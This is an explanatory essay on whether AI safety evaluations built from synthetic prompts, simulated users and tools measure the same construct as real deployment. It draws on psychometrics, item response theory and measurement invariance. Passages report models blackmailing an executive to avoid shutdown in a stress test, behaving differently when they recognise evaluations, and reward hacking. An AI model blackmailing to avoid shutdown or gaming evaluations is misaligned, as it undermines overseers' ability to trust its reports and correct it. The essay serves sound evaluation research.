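# Whether AI safety evaluations built from synthetic inputs measure the same thing as real use

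## Synthetic tests, real use and what it means to measure a construct

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model behaves in harmful or unwanted ways. An evaluator gives the model a set of inputs and scores its responses. Most of the models tested are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, or agents built on them, which can also run commands and use other software. Developers run these tests before releasing a model and publish many of the results in a system card, a document that accompanies the release. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) says that the scores drive leaderboards, release decisions and marketing.

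Many of the inputs in these tests are synthetic, meaning that a person or a model made the prompt, conversation, simulated user or environment for the test. A deployment input is what a model receives in real use. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard test sets for comparing models. It found that 89% use fixed, pre-defined data and 68% rely on single exchanges of one prompt and one reply, although people often use AI systems over many turns. People still treat the scores as evidence about real use, and the paper warns that good scores can foster a false sense of security. Whether the scores justify conclusions about real use depends on what the test measures and what would count as "the same thing" in real use.

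### What a model can do and what it tends to do

Evaluators distinguish capabilities, which are what a system can do, from propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It finds the best allocation when those details are absent but allocates unfairly when they are present. In safety testing, knowing how to make a nerve agent is a capability, while a tendency to explain the method to a stranger who asks is a propensity. Propensities are the main concern here.

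Synthetic inputs are a bigger problem for measuring propensities than for measuring capabilities. If a model solves a hard problem in an artificial setting, it can solve that problem, and the artificiality hardly matters. A propensity, however, depends on circumstances. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), which set out the modern idea of what a psychological test measures, describes an attribute through statements that people who have it will, in situation X, act in manner Y with a stated probability, so the situation is part of the claim. A model that refuses a harmful request in a test has shown how it acts in that situation. Applying the result to real use still requires an argument that a real conversation is a situation of the same kind.

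### Kinds of test input

The oldest method is to write prompts by hand. *XSTest* (2023), a test for over-cautious refusals, includes a question about how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a running program. A model that refuses has misunderstood the question because of the word "kill". Real users would send some types of prompt in the set more often than others.

Language models can also write the prompts. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline built at Google in which one model splits a topic such as self-harm into three levels of sub-topics. Another model searches for published documents about them and extracts details such as the country and the social group affected. A template then combines these into a query.

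A simulated user is a language model that plays the human in a conversation. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) uses Petri, an automated auditing tool. An "auditor" model receives a short instruction about what to probe, then talks to the tested model for up to 30 turns. It might build rapport before slipping a harmful request into routine work. A separate model then scores the transcript.

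Petri's auditor also invents the replies when the tested model tries to read a file or send an email, which makes it a simulated tool environment. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a similar setup for customer-service agents at the bank Nubank. The agent under test sees the real definitions of the bank's tools, but tools that depend on stored data return made-up answers in the correct format.

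Other tests start from real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a type of OpenAI test called Challenging Prompts, made up of user prompts that had already led a model to misbehave. The researchers also use a method they call deployment simulation, in which they cut off real conversations after a user's message and have a new model write the next response.

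| Kind of input | Who wrote it | Why it is in the test | What surrounds the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written prompt | A test author | It probes a chosen behaviour | Usually nothing but the prompt |
| Model-generated prompt | A language model | It probes a chosen behaviour, often to provoke failures | Usually nothing but the prompt |
| Simulated user | A language model, turn by turn | An instruction names the behaviour to probe | An invented conversation |
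| Simulated tool environment | A person or a model | It lets an agent act without real consequences | Real or invented tools with invented replies |
| Selected real prompt | A user | It caused a failure before | A test set-up |
| Replayed real conversation | A user and an earlier model | Random draw from real traffic | A copy of the product, less exact where tools are involved |

### Three differences between synthetic and real

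As the table suggests, "synthetic" covers three separate differences from real use. Authorship is who wrote the input. Selection is how the input was chosen for the test. Environment is everything else the model sees or can act on, such as the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the available tools and the files they open. A test can be realistic in one respect and artificial in another. For instance, real users wrote the Challenging Prompts, but the set does not represent a typical day's traffic.

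In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, most of them tests of capability, and recorded separately how items were written and how they were selected. New items written by hand appeared in 43.3% of the benchmarks and items generated by language models in 31.2%, with many benchmarks using both. Some benchmarks (12.3%) relied entirely on readily available data, and only 17.1% drew any of their items at random from a defined range of tasks.

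Selection can change a safety estimate by orders of magnitude. Yu and colleagues multiply a model's failure rate on each type of request by how common that type is in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse 2.2% of test prompts about self-harm and 15.2% of those about sexual content. Requests for sexual content are also more than a hundred times as common in WildChat. Multiplying the two factors gives about one failure per 100,000 real queries for self-harm and about 900 for sexual content. Yu and colleagues print a smaller figure for sexual content, which does not follow from their two factors. The calculation corrects only for selection. It assumes that the model would refuse real requests exactly as often as test prompts of the same type, and therefore that authorship and environment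 make no difference.

The effect of who wrote the prompts is harder to isolate. Rashid and colleagues report that their generated queries produced failure rates up to five times higher than prompts written by people. But they judged a test set by how many failures it finds and designed theirs to find many, so the result cannot show that prompts are harder simply because a model wrote them.

Ahlqvist and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison for environment. They kept the same auditor but placed the tested model inside a real coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, so that the system prompt and tool definitions matched those of an ordinary coding session. They then showed the tested model pairs of transcripts, one from a test and one from real use, and asked which was more realistic. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the test transcript in 9% of pairs without the coding agent and in 21% with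 it. The figure would have been about 50% if the two had been indistinguishable. Even with inputs from real users, Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest forecasting errors to differences between the replay environment and the live product.

### Constructs, validity and graders

A test's construct is the property it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl defined a construct as a postulated attribute of people, "assumed to be reflected in test performance". Unlike a person's height, a construct cannot be measured directly, a contrast that *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) draws for language models. A model's tendency to comply with harmful requests is a construct, and an evaluator sees only the model's responses to particular items. An item is one test input together with the rule for scoring the response.

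Anyone who claims that a synthetic test and real use measure the same construct has to name the construct, because "safety" as a whole is too broad to be one. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared the scores of 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and found that three underlying factors, which they called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variation between models. A single factor explained 47%. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards a model for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A model can do better on the harmful requests by refusing more of everything, which lowers its score on OR-Bench-Hard.

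Whether a test measures what it should is usually called its validity, but psychologists disagree about what the word means. *Evidence for Test Validation* (Sireci and Benítez, 2023) follows the US professional testing standards, which define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. By this definition, a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. For example, a set of synthetic prompts might be good enough for checking whether a new version of a model has become worse, but useless for predicting how many users will receive harmful advice.

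Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, proposed a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Correlation between the two is therefore not enough. If a model refuses partly because it recognises a test, its score has two causes, and only one of them is the tendency the evaluator wanted to measure. This is true even if the scores track behaviour in real use. The American standards focus on the decision that someone will base on a score, whereas Borsboom and colleagues focus on what produced it. Both matter for synthetic tests, and evidence on one does not settle the other.

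Two tests can also produce different scores because of the grader, the person, classifier or language model that scores each response. Some benchmarks simply search the response for set phrases. Rashid and colleagues had people check 700 of their automated ratings and found 60 errors, or 8.6%. If a grader makes more mistakes on the untidy responses from real conversations, scores on synthetic and real inputs will differ even when the model behaves the same way on both.

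### From a trait to single responses

Item response theory (IRT) is a family of statistical models that links a construct to individual responses. It represents the construct by a latent trait, an unobserved number written θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat AI models as the test-takers and prompts as the items, and use the two-parameter version:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here P(safe) is the probability that a model with trait level θ responds safely to an item. The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which half of responses are safe. Its discrimination, a, sets how sharply the probability rises around that level. When a is high, the item separates models just below b from models just above it.

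In an invented example, a blunt request for bomb-making instructions has a = 1 and b = −1, so even a fairly weak model usually refuses it. A harmful request disguised as routine office work has a = 2 and b = 1. Model A has θ = 0 and model B has θ = 2. For model A and the blunt request, a(θ − b) = 1 × (0 + 1) = 1, so the probability of refusal is 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or 0.73. For the disguised request, a(θ − b) = 2 × (0 − 1) = −2, and the probability falls to 0.12.

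| Probability of a safe response | Blunt request | Disguised request |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (θ = 0) | 0.73 | 0.12 |
| Model B (θ = 2) | 0.95 | 0.88 |

Model A fails on 27% of attempts at the blunt request and 88% of attempts at the disguised one, although its trait level is the same for both. The disguised request also distinguishes the two models far better, because their failure rates differ by 76 percentage points on it and by 22 on the blunt request.

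Analysts don't know θ, a or b beforehand, so they estimate them together from many models' responses to many items. Once they have the item parameters, they can place models on one scale even if the models answered different items. This makes IRT useful for comparing synthetic inputs with real ones, but only if the items relate to the trait in the same way in both conditions, a requirement called measurement invariance. A good statistical fit does not establish measurement invariance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reproduced several full benchmark scores from about ten well-chosen items, but note that this does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

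The formula also assumes that more of the trait is always better. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object that many propensities can be too strong as well as too weak. For example, a model with a very strong tendency to refuse will fail the question about the Python process. Their alternative multiplies a rising curve by a falling one, so that success is likely only within a band of trait levels. The simpler formula still works where every item is a harmful request, provided that a separate test covers over-refusal.

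### Four meanings of "the same"

The claim that a synthetic test and real use measure the same construct can mean four different things, and later sections take them apart.

It can mean that the same trait underlies both sets of responses. The blunt and disguised requests meet this condition, because the example gave each model a single θ. Their failure rates still differ greatly, so a difference in rates is not by itself evidence that two tests measure different things. An evaluator needs a shared trait to predict behaviour in untested situations.

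A weaker claim is that models rank in the same order on synthetic inputs and in real use. Researchers usually check this with a rank correlation, which measures how closely two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1. Model B comes out safer than model A on both requests, which may be enough for someone choosing between them. But two tests can agree fairly well on order while measuring different traits. In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data, refusal strictness and contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65, but only the refusal benchmarks showed the trade-off with over-refusal.

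"The same" can also mean equal failure rates, so that a model that fails on 2% of test inputs also fails on 2% of comparable inputs in real use. Estimating the number of harmful responses after release requires the rates to match, which depends heavily on how the inputs are selected. Equal rates can be a coincidence, since a model might fail on 2% of synthetic prompts about weapons and on 2% of real conversations about medication.

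The most detailed comparison pairs each real input with a synthetic version that makes the same request. Because a model's responses vary from one run to the next, researchers need to compare the probability of a safe response to each input in a pair. If the probabilities agree for every pair, rewriting the requests has not changed how the model handles them. The overall failure rate in real use could still differ greatly from the test's, because users may send those requests in quite different proportions or send others that no pair covers.

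## Four views of what a synthetic test can show

Evaluators disagree about how much a synthetic test must share with real use before its results count as evidence. Some are satisfied if the test ranks models in the same order as real use does. Others first want proof that it measures the same trait. A third group accepts only inputs sampled from real use. A fourth, people who write stress tests, wants no ordinary conversations in them. Few researchers hold any of these views in its pure form. For example, the OpenAI researchers who argue for sampling real traffic also argue for keeping stress tests.

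### The order of models is enough

A developer replacing one model with another, or a company choosing between two suppliers, mainly needs to know which model is safer. Williams and colleagues write that "the simplest question" for deployment decisions is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common after release. A synthetic test can show this even if all its failure rates are wrong, as long as they are wrong by about the same amount for every model.

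The argument relies on averaging. Rewriting a real request as a test prompt changes each model's chance of failing on it. Part of the change is common to all models, perhaps because test prompts are blunter than real ones, and this part cancels when an evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's. The rest varies from item to item. If it has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and is independent across items and models, then over 400 items it averages out to an error of about 1 point in each model's score and 1.4 points in the difference between two models. A model that is really 5 points safer would then score as less safe about once in 5,000 tests, ignoring chance variation between runs.

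Research on image recognition gives this argument some support. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by following the original procedure (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new test set but stayed in nearly the same order. Salaudeen and Hardt built a collection deliberately unlike ImageNet and trained well-known model designs on it from scratch (*ImageNot*, 2024). The designs ranked as they had on ImageNet. Both studies used real images and measured a capability, so they support the argument as it applies to safety tests only by analogy.

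In AI safety, this view is more common as a practice than as a theory. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says that the company uses its Challenging Prompts for system cards and launch decisions. Prompts selected because they caused failures can be used to compare models, but not to measure the failure rate in real use.

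Averaging removes only errors that are unrelated to which model is being tested. If the less safe model in the example recognises tests and behaves 6 points better in them, it will score about 1 point higher than the safer model, and adding items will only make this wrong ranking more certain.

The ranking of models can also depend on the mix of items. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues point out in *Position* (2026) that MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Suppose one model answers 80% of the law questions and 40% of the chemistry questions correctly, and another answers 76% and 60%. The first model scores higher across all the questions, 74.1% to 73.7%, but would score lower if the two subjects counted equally. A safety test with many prompts about weapons and few about medication has the same problem.

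The order of the two models also does not show whether either is safe enough to release. To decide that, a developer needs to know how much harm to expect, and Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the actual harm.

### Invariance has to come first

Researchers who apply measurement theory to AI want more than a matching order. Sühr and colleagues imagine a heart rate monitor attached to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse, so a reading of 0 would not mean it had died. For the same reason, they object to giving language models human personality and intelligence tests. Psychologists choose and score the items using responses from a particular population, such as English-speaking adults. Outside that population, the items may relate to the trait differently or not at all. Sühr and colleagues therefore call measurement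 invariance, meaning that items relate to the trait in the same way across populations, "a necessary condition" for valid comparisons between them.

This argument is about changing the test-taker from a person to a model, whereas synthetic tests keep the same test-taker and change the inputs. The reasoning still applies, because an evaluator can infer a trait from a score only through the relation between the test items and that trait. If nobody has checked that relation for real inputs, a model's score on synthetic ones could reflect something that plays no part in real use.

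On this view, even identical results on synthetic and real inputs are weak evidence that the two measure the same thing. Sühr and colleagues discuss the claim that language models have human-like personalities because their average scores on a standard personality test resemble people's. The test uses a scale from 1 to 5, and human averages in one reference sample ran from 2.89 to 3.66 across the traits. But a model that gives the same answer to every question also scores near the middle, because some questions are scored in reverse. Borrowing a phrase from the psychologist Paul Meehl, they ask for studies that put a claim in "grave danger", meaning that a false claim would probably fail them. In safety testing, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any set of harmful requests, real or synthetic, so its matching scores are no evidence that the two sets measure the same thing.

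Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, reaches a similar position from laboratory biology: "A result can be valid without supporting the broader claim". A drug may slow the growth of two lines of lung cancer cells in a dish but fail in an animal because it never reaches the tumour. Likewise, a model may find errors deliberately inserted into published laboratory protocols, but that is no direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. Further experiments can supply the missing step once someone notices the gap, and Batalis does not take the gap as a criticism of the tests themselves.

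Others have turned the idea into advice for test builders. In their benchmark review, Bean and colleagues first recommend defining the phenomenon to be measured. In *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for a $5 million grant programme, Anthropic asks for "a clearly defined construct", including what counts as a pass or a fail. Salaudeen, who worked on both *ImageNot* and *Position*, and other colleagues have proposed a framework that matches each kind of claim about a model to the evidence it needs. A researcher can evidently accept rankings as evidence for one claim and demand much more for another.

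Showing invariance is much harder than asking for a definition, because it takes responses from many models to both kinds of input, and a developer has no real-use responses from a model it has not yet released. The developer can check invariance on earlier models and assume that it still holds, but a new model may be better at recognising tests. Exact invariance is also so strict that, with enough data, a statistical test would reject it for almost any pair of conditions. Requiring it before applying any conclusion to real use would force developers to ignore most of their evidence. Sühr and colleagues mention weaker forms, which let some item parameters differ between groups, but anyone using these in practice has to work out which differences matter for the decision at hand.

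### Only real inputs represent real use

The case for sampling real inputs is much older than language models. Egon Brunswik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in the 1940s and 1950s that psychologists sampled people carefully but gave little thought to sampling situations. A typical experiment varied one factor and held the others constant in a setting the experimenter had invented. Its result might hold for most people but apply to few situations outside the laboratory. Brunswik proposed sampling situations from the environment in which people live, an approach he called representative design. In his study of size perception, published in 1944, an experimenter accompanied a student through her daily life, stopped her at irregular intervals and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at.

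The same argument for AI models fits into two short formulas. A model's failure rate in real use is an average over situations:

R = Σ p(x) f(x)

Here p(x) is the share of real use that situation x makes up, and f(x) is the model's probability of failing in it. A test gives a different average:

T = Σ q(x) f(x)

where q(x) is the situation's share of the test. If an evaluator chooses prompts because models fail on them, q(x) is large where f(x) is large, and T will usually be higher than R. An evaluator who knew both shares could correct for this by weighting each response by p(x)/q(x). But the author of a synthetic test rarely knows p(x) for anything narrower than a broad category, such as requests about self-harm. If the test leaves a situation out altogether, q(x) is zero and no weighting can restore it. Sampling at random from real traffic avoids both difficulties, because each situation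 then turns up in the sample about as often as it does in use.

Williams and colleagues describe the usual handcrafted, synthetic and adversarial prompts as "a deliberately distorted slice of possible inputs". Their deployment simulation instead samples uniformly from recent ChatGPT conversations, so evaluators don't have to guess beforehand which situations will cause trouble. They only have to sample enough conversations and use a method sensitive enough to spot the misbehaviour in them. OpenAI adds that evaluators can improve coverage by running more conversations, which takes computing power instead of the manual work of designing new tests.

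But real conversations are not automatically representative. Williams and colleagues used only conversations from people who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and they left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so their failure rates describe only part of real use. The conversations also come from the past, and people may ask a more capable model for different things. Replays of real agent work are also partly synthetic, because OpenAI has another model invent the tools' replies to avoid running old commands on live systems, which could be dangerous.

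Access is also a problem because developers keep most real conversations private. Outside researchers can replay the public WildChat collection. A companion post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that WildChat still helps predict behaviour in current use, despite a gap of two to three years between the two. The predictions are worst where use has changed most, especially for technical work and agents. If only real inputs counted, outside researchers would therefore have the weakest evidence on the systems that are changing fastest.

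### Stress tests should not resemble ordinary use

Stress tests put an AI model in a rare and serious situation because evaluators cannot wait for it to arise, just as car makers stage head-on collisions instead of sampling ordinary journeys. OpenAI's researchers accept this reasoning, and Williams and colleagues call conventional tests "crucial for stress-testing and capturing tail risks", meaning risks that are very unlikely but may be severe.

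OpenAI says that its replays cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and gives the example of a failure that happens once in ten million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing such a failure. An evaluator would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A product that handled 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten of these failures daily. If each could contribute to a death, evaluators could not call the model safe on the basis of a method that usually misses them.

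A single failure in a stress test can prove that a behaviour exists, though estimating its rate takes many observations. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave models access to the email of an invented company. The emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Models from several developers threatened to expose the affair. The researchers said they had seen no evidence of such behaviour in real deployments. Defenders of stress tests don't see this as an objection, because ordinary use hardly ever puts a model in this position.

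Passing a stress test is weak evidence of safety, because a model that behaves well in one invented crisis may behave badly in the next. The failure rate in a stress test also depends on how hard its author tried to provoke failures, so it cannot substitute for the failure rate in real use.

Even the claim that a behaviour exists depends on some similarity between the test and real use. A failure shows what the model did in an invented situation. To conclude that it would do the same in a real crisis, an evaluator has to assume that the model treats the two alike. If the model treats the scene as fiction and plays the villain, the result is evidence about role-play and may not carry over to real use. Synthetic tests can also make models look less safe than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found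 that six models behaved worse in safety tests of agents than in comparable real situations.

This defence does not apply to many synthetic tests. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 check for familiar risks with predetermined triggers, and only two check for unforeseen failures. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, although severity is the main reason for studying rare events. A fixed list of well-known harmful requests, with every failure weighted equally, is a poor guide to rare disasters and is not a sample of real use.

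### How OpenAI and Anthropic describe their own tests

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) combines several of these views by giving each method its own job. It assigns known risks to "static evals", which are fixed sets of test inputs. OpenAI uses monitoring and deployment simulation to understand behaviour during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which an auditor tries to provoke bad behaviour, for stress-testing. It says all of these methods have shortcomings. For static evals, it discusses evaluation awareness and external validity, meaning whether results hold outside the test.

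In its earlier post on deployment simulation, OpenAI considers conventional tests better for rare but severe risks, and replayed conversations better for the range of problems that users are likely to meet. It warns that conventional tests may contain obvious signs of being tests, particularly when they use synthetic data. But it says that many of its own conventional tests draw on real traffic. Those tests differ from replays mainly in how OpenAI selected the inputs, rather than who wrote them.

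In its November 2026 account, Anthropic is more cautious about what a score means. It defines a safety evaluation by the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?" Some inputs are requests for something harmful, and others are innocent requests with a high risk of accidental harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. The answer concerns only the specific input. Anthropic writes that a safety claim is "only as sound as the eval behind it" and that researchers have repeatedly found AI evaluations easy to game. In effect, this is a warning about Anthropic's own announcements, since the company defines "safer" by scores on such tests.

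In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), the research organisation Transluce says its staff will spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend. Transluce plans to share its findings with both the company and the public, so outsiders may soon be able to judge some of these tests for themselves.

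### Where evidence could decide

Some of the disagreement is about which decision a test should inform, and no experiment can settle that. Other points depend on facts about models and users:

- **Does the gap between synthetic and real inputs differ from model to model?** If every model's failure rate shifts by about the same amount, rankings carry over and choosing between models is fairly safe. If the shifts vary by more than the typical difference between models, larger tests will not help.

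- **Do models at the same trait level respond alike to a real request and its synthetic version?** Matched pairs can show this one item at a time. A few bad items would be a reason to repair a test, while differences throughout would support those who refuse to carry over any conclusion.

- **Does a model act differently because it recognises a test?** Recognition alone may matter less than what the model thinks the test is for. Hsu and Arnesen found no significant change when they merely told agents that they were in an evaluation, but a large one when they named its objective.

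- **Do simulated users lead models into the same failures as people do?** A simulated user can match people's opening messages and still react differently when the model refuses or makes a mistake.

- **Do random samples of real conversations predict failures after release better than selected or synthetic prompts?** The comparison has to correct for how common each type of request is. If the advantage then disappears, selection was the problem and synthetic prompts with the right weights would do. If it remains, authorship or environment matters too.

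- **When a situation from a stress test does arise in real use, does the model behave as it did in the test?** This is the hardest question to study, because the situations are rare by design. Records of incidents and of agents at work can provide some cases, but an evaluator also needs the cases in which the model behaved well, and those seldom attract attention.

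## Measurement invariance between synthetic and real inputs

Psychologists routinely test for measurement invariance to check whether a questionnaire works the same way for two groups of people, and evaluators can adapt the procedure to compare synthetic inputs with real ones. Suppose that model A refuses 60% of a set of invented requests for malware and model B refuses 80%. An evaluator might conclude that B will also be safer on real requests, that its refusal rate on them will be 20 percentage points higher than A's, or that it will refuse 80% of them. Each conclusion requires a stronger assumption than the one before it, and these assumptions roughly correspond to the levels of measurement invariance.

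### One equation for each source

The procedure uses a factor model, which treats a score as a straight-line function of the latent trait:

x = ν + λθ + ε

Here x is a model's score on an item or a group of similar items, such as the percentage of malware requests it refuses. The intercept, ν, is the expected score of a model whose trait level θ is zero. The loading, λ, is how many points the score rises when θ rises by one unit. The last term, ε, covers everything else that affects the score, including chance variation between runs and peculiarities of the requests.

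If the source of the input matters, synthetic and real requests need separate equations:

x_syn = ν_syn + λ_syn θ + ε_syn

x_real = ν_real + λ_real θ + ε_real

The psychometrician William Meredith published the standard definition of invariance in 1993. Sühr and colleagues write it, in slightly different notation, as F(X | θ, g) = F(X | θ), where F is the distribution of the responses X, θ is the trait level, and g is the group. If g is the source of the input, the definition means that learning whether the inputs were synthetic would not help someone who knows a model's trait level predict its responses. In practice, analysts compare the parameters of the two equations one kind at a time.

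### The four levels

Configural invariance requires the synthetic and real sets to have the same number of traits, with each item depending on the same trait in both. The parameter values can differ. Configural invariance would fail if responses to synthetic requests about malware and self-harm both reflected a single tendency to refuse, while responses to the real requests reflected two separate tendencies. If it holds, an evaluator can say that the synthetic test divides behaviour into the right kinds of tendency. If the trait itself is also the same, models should rank in roughly the same order in real use, but none of the numbers from the synthetic test can be assumed to apply there.

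Metric invariance, which Meredith and Teresi (2006) also call weak invariance in *An essay on measurement and factorial invariance*, adds the requirement that loadings be equal. One unit of the trait then corresponds to the same number of points in both sets, so a gap between two models stays the same size even if both do worse in real use. A developer needs this level to know how much safer a new version is.

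Scalar (or strong) invariance also requires equal intercepts. A model with a given trait level then has the same expected score on synthetic and real inputs, so its failure rate on these kinds of request is the same in real use. Its overall failure rate in real use still depends on how often users make each kind of request. Intercepts matter more than loadings for conclusions about failure rates. *Analyzing Observed Composite Differences Across Groups* found that unequal intercepts substantially distort the difference between two groups' average scores, whereas unequal loadings have only small effects.

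The table continues the example. Model A has a trait level of 0 and model B has a trait level of 2. On the synthetic requests, the intercept is 60 and the loading is 10.

| Highest level that holds | Intercept for real requests | Loading for real requests | Model A refuses | Model B refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 70 | 4 | 70% | 78% |
| Metric | 45 | 10 | 45% | 65% |
| Scalar | 60 | 10 | 60% | 80% |

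Strict invariance, the highest level, also requires the variance of ε to be equal for synthetic and real inputs, so that scores scatter equally widely around their expected values. If a developer releases only models that respond safely to at least 95% of test requests, and scores on real requests scatter more widely, then more of the models that pass will fall below 95% in use. Under strict invariance, the test's margin of error would also apply to real requests.

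To test the levels, an analyst fits nested models, each a restricted version of the one before. The first leaves all the parameters free, the second forces the loadings to be equal, the third also forces the intercepts to be equal, and the fourth adds the variances of ε. Each restriction makes the fit a little worse, so the analyst has to decide how much worse is acceptable. Because the traditional chi-square test rejects even trivial differences in large samples, analysts often use the comparative fit index (CFI), which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much better a model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) describes a common rule that the CFI should not fall by more than 0.01 from one level to the next.

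Suppose the CFI falls from 0.965 to 0.960 when the analyst equalises the loadings, and to 0.925 when the analyst equalises the intercepts as well. The analyst would accept metric invariance and reject scalar invariance, so gaps between models would carry over from synthetic to real inputs but failure rates would not. The 0.01 rule is only a convention. *Structural validation of a brief, multidimensional measure of psychological flexibility and inflexibility*, a study of a questionnaire for adolescents, notes that no criteria are universally accepted. Researchers developed the rule for questionnaires answered by hundreds of people, and the CFI is much less stable with a few dozen AI models.

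### Safe or unsafe responses

A linear model works for percentages in the middle of the scale, but a grader usually scores a single response as safe or unsafe. For such scores, analysts assume an unobserved continuous quantity, x* = λθ + ε, and count the response as safe when x* is above a threshold, τ. To test scalar invariance, they then compare thresholds instead of intercepts.

If ε follows a logistic distribution with a fixed spread, this is the two-parameter IRT formula, with discrimination a = λ and difficulty b = τ/λ. Metric invariance therefore means equal discriminations, and scalar invariance means equal difficulties as well. Strict invariance is harder to examine because yes-or-no scores contain no separate information about the spread of ε. Analysts have to fix that spread, so if real inputs differ only in producing noisier behaviour, the extra noise will look like lower discrimination.

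Equal discriminations also preserve less than equal loadings do in the straight-line model, because they keep the gap between two models the same only on the log-odds scale, not in percentage points. For example, on the blunt request for bomb-making instructions, with a = 1 and b = −1, model A fails 27% of the time and model B 5%. If the real version has the same discrimination but a difficulty of 1, model A fails 73% of the time and model B 27%, so the gap grows from 22 percentage points to 46. For yes-or-no scores, metric invariance alone therefore does not guarantee that a 22-point improvement on synthetic inputs will be a 22-point improvement in real use.

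### When the same models answer both sets

Most studies of invariance compare different groups of people, such as speakers of two languages, whereas a comparison of synthetic and real inputs keeps the models the same and changes only the inputs. The closest parallel in psychology is a study that tests the same people twice. Wu, Li and Zumbo include such studies among those their advice on invariance covers.

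In this design, an evaluator can take a real request, rewrite it as a test prompt and give both versions to every model, whereas cross-cultural researchers cannot assign people to a nationality. *Don't let MI be misunderstood* treats measurement invariance as a causal concept. In these terms, the question is whether changing a prompt's source changes the response by any route other than the trait, which an experiment can answer more directly than a survey can. The analyst has to let the errors of a matched pair correlate, because both versions share the same content. Otherwise, a model's unusual reaction to one topic would look like evidence about the general trait.

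A second advantage is that each model has a score on both the synthetic set and the real set, so researchers can calculate the correlation between the two underlying traits. This correlation is the most direct test of whether both sets measure one construct. Researchers couldn't calculate it from two separate groups of people, because no one would be in both groups.

The raw correlation between the scores is usually too low, because each score contains chance error that is unrelated to the other. A score's reliability, R, is the share of its variation between models that is not chance error. Independent errors widen the spread of both scores but add nothing to what they have in common. The correction for unreliability removes that extra spread:

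ρ = r / √(R_syn × R_real)

Suppose that the observed correlation r is 0.72 and that the reliabilities are 0.90 for the synthetic set and 0.80 for the real one. At these reliabilities, even two tests of exactly the same trait would have an observed correlation of only about 0.85, the square root of 0.90 × 0.80. Measurement error therefore explains part of the gap between 0.72 and a perfect correlation. Dividing 0.72 by 0.85 corrects for this error and gives a correlation of about 0.85 between the two traits, which still leaves about 28% of the variation in the deployment trait unexplained by the synthetic trait.

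The corrected correlation is also uncertain. With 30 models, its 95% confidence interval in this example runs from about 0.57 to just above 1, which is compatible with either one trait or two that are only moderately related. A true correlation can't exceed 1, but the corrected estimate can, because the formula divides one estimate by others. If the evaluator estimates the reliabilities by running the same prompts twice, they leave out the error from the choice of prompts, and the correction will be too small.

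Other errors push the correlation upwards. If the same grader scores both sets and is too lenient towards one developer's style of answer, that developer's scores rise on both. Newer models may also be better than older ones at almost everything, so any two tests would correlate across a sample that spans several years. Separate traits can correlate too, as refusal strictness and contextual harm did in Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' data. A correlation of 0.85 is therefore good evidence that both sets measure the same trait only if the synthetic score for that trait correlates clearly more strongly with its real-use score than with scores for other traits.

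### What a perfect correlation leaves open

Even a correlation of 1 does not determine failure rates, because a correlation does not depend on the average level of a score or its units. The two versions of the bomb-making request depend on the same trait, so the correlation between the traits behind them is exactly 1, but Model A fails on 27% of one version and 73% of the other.

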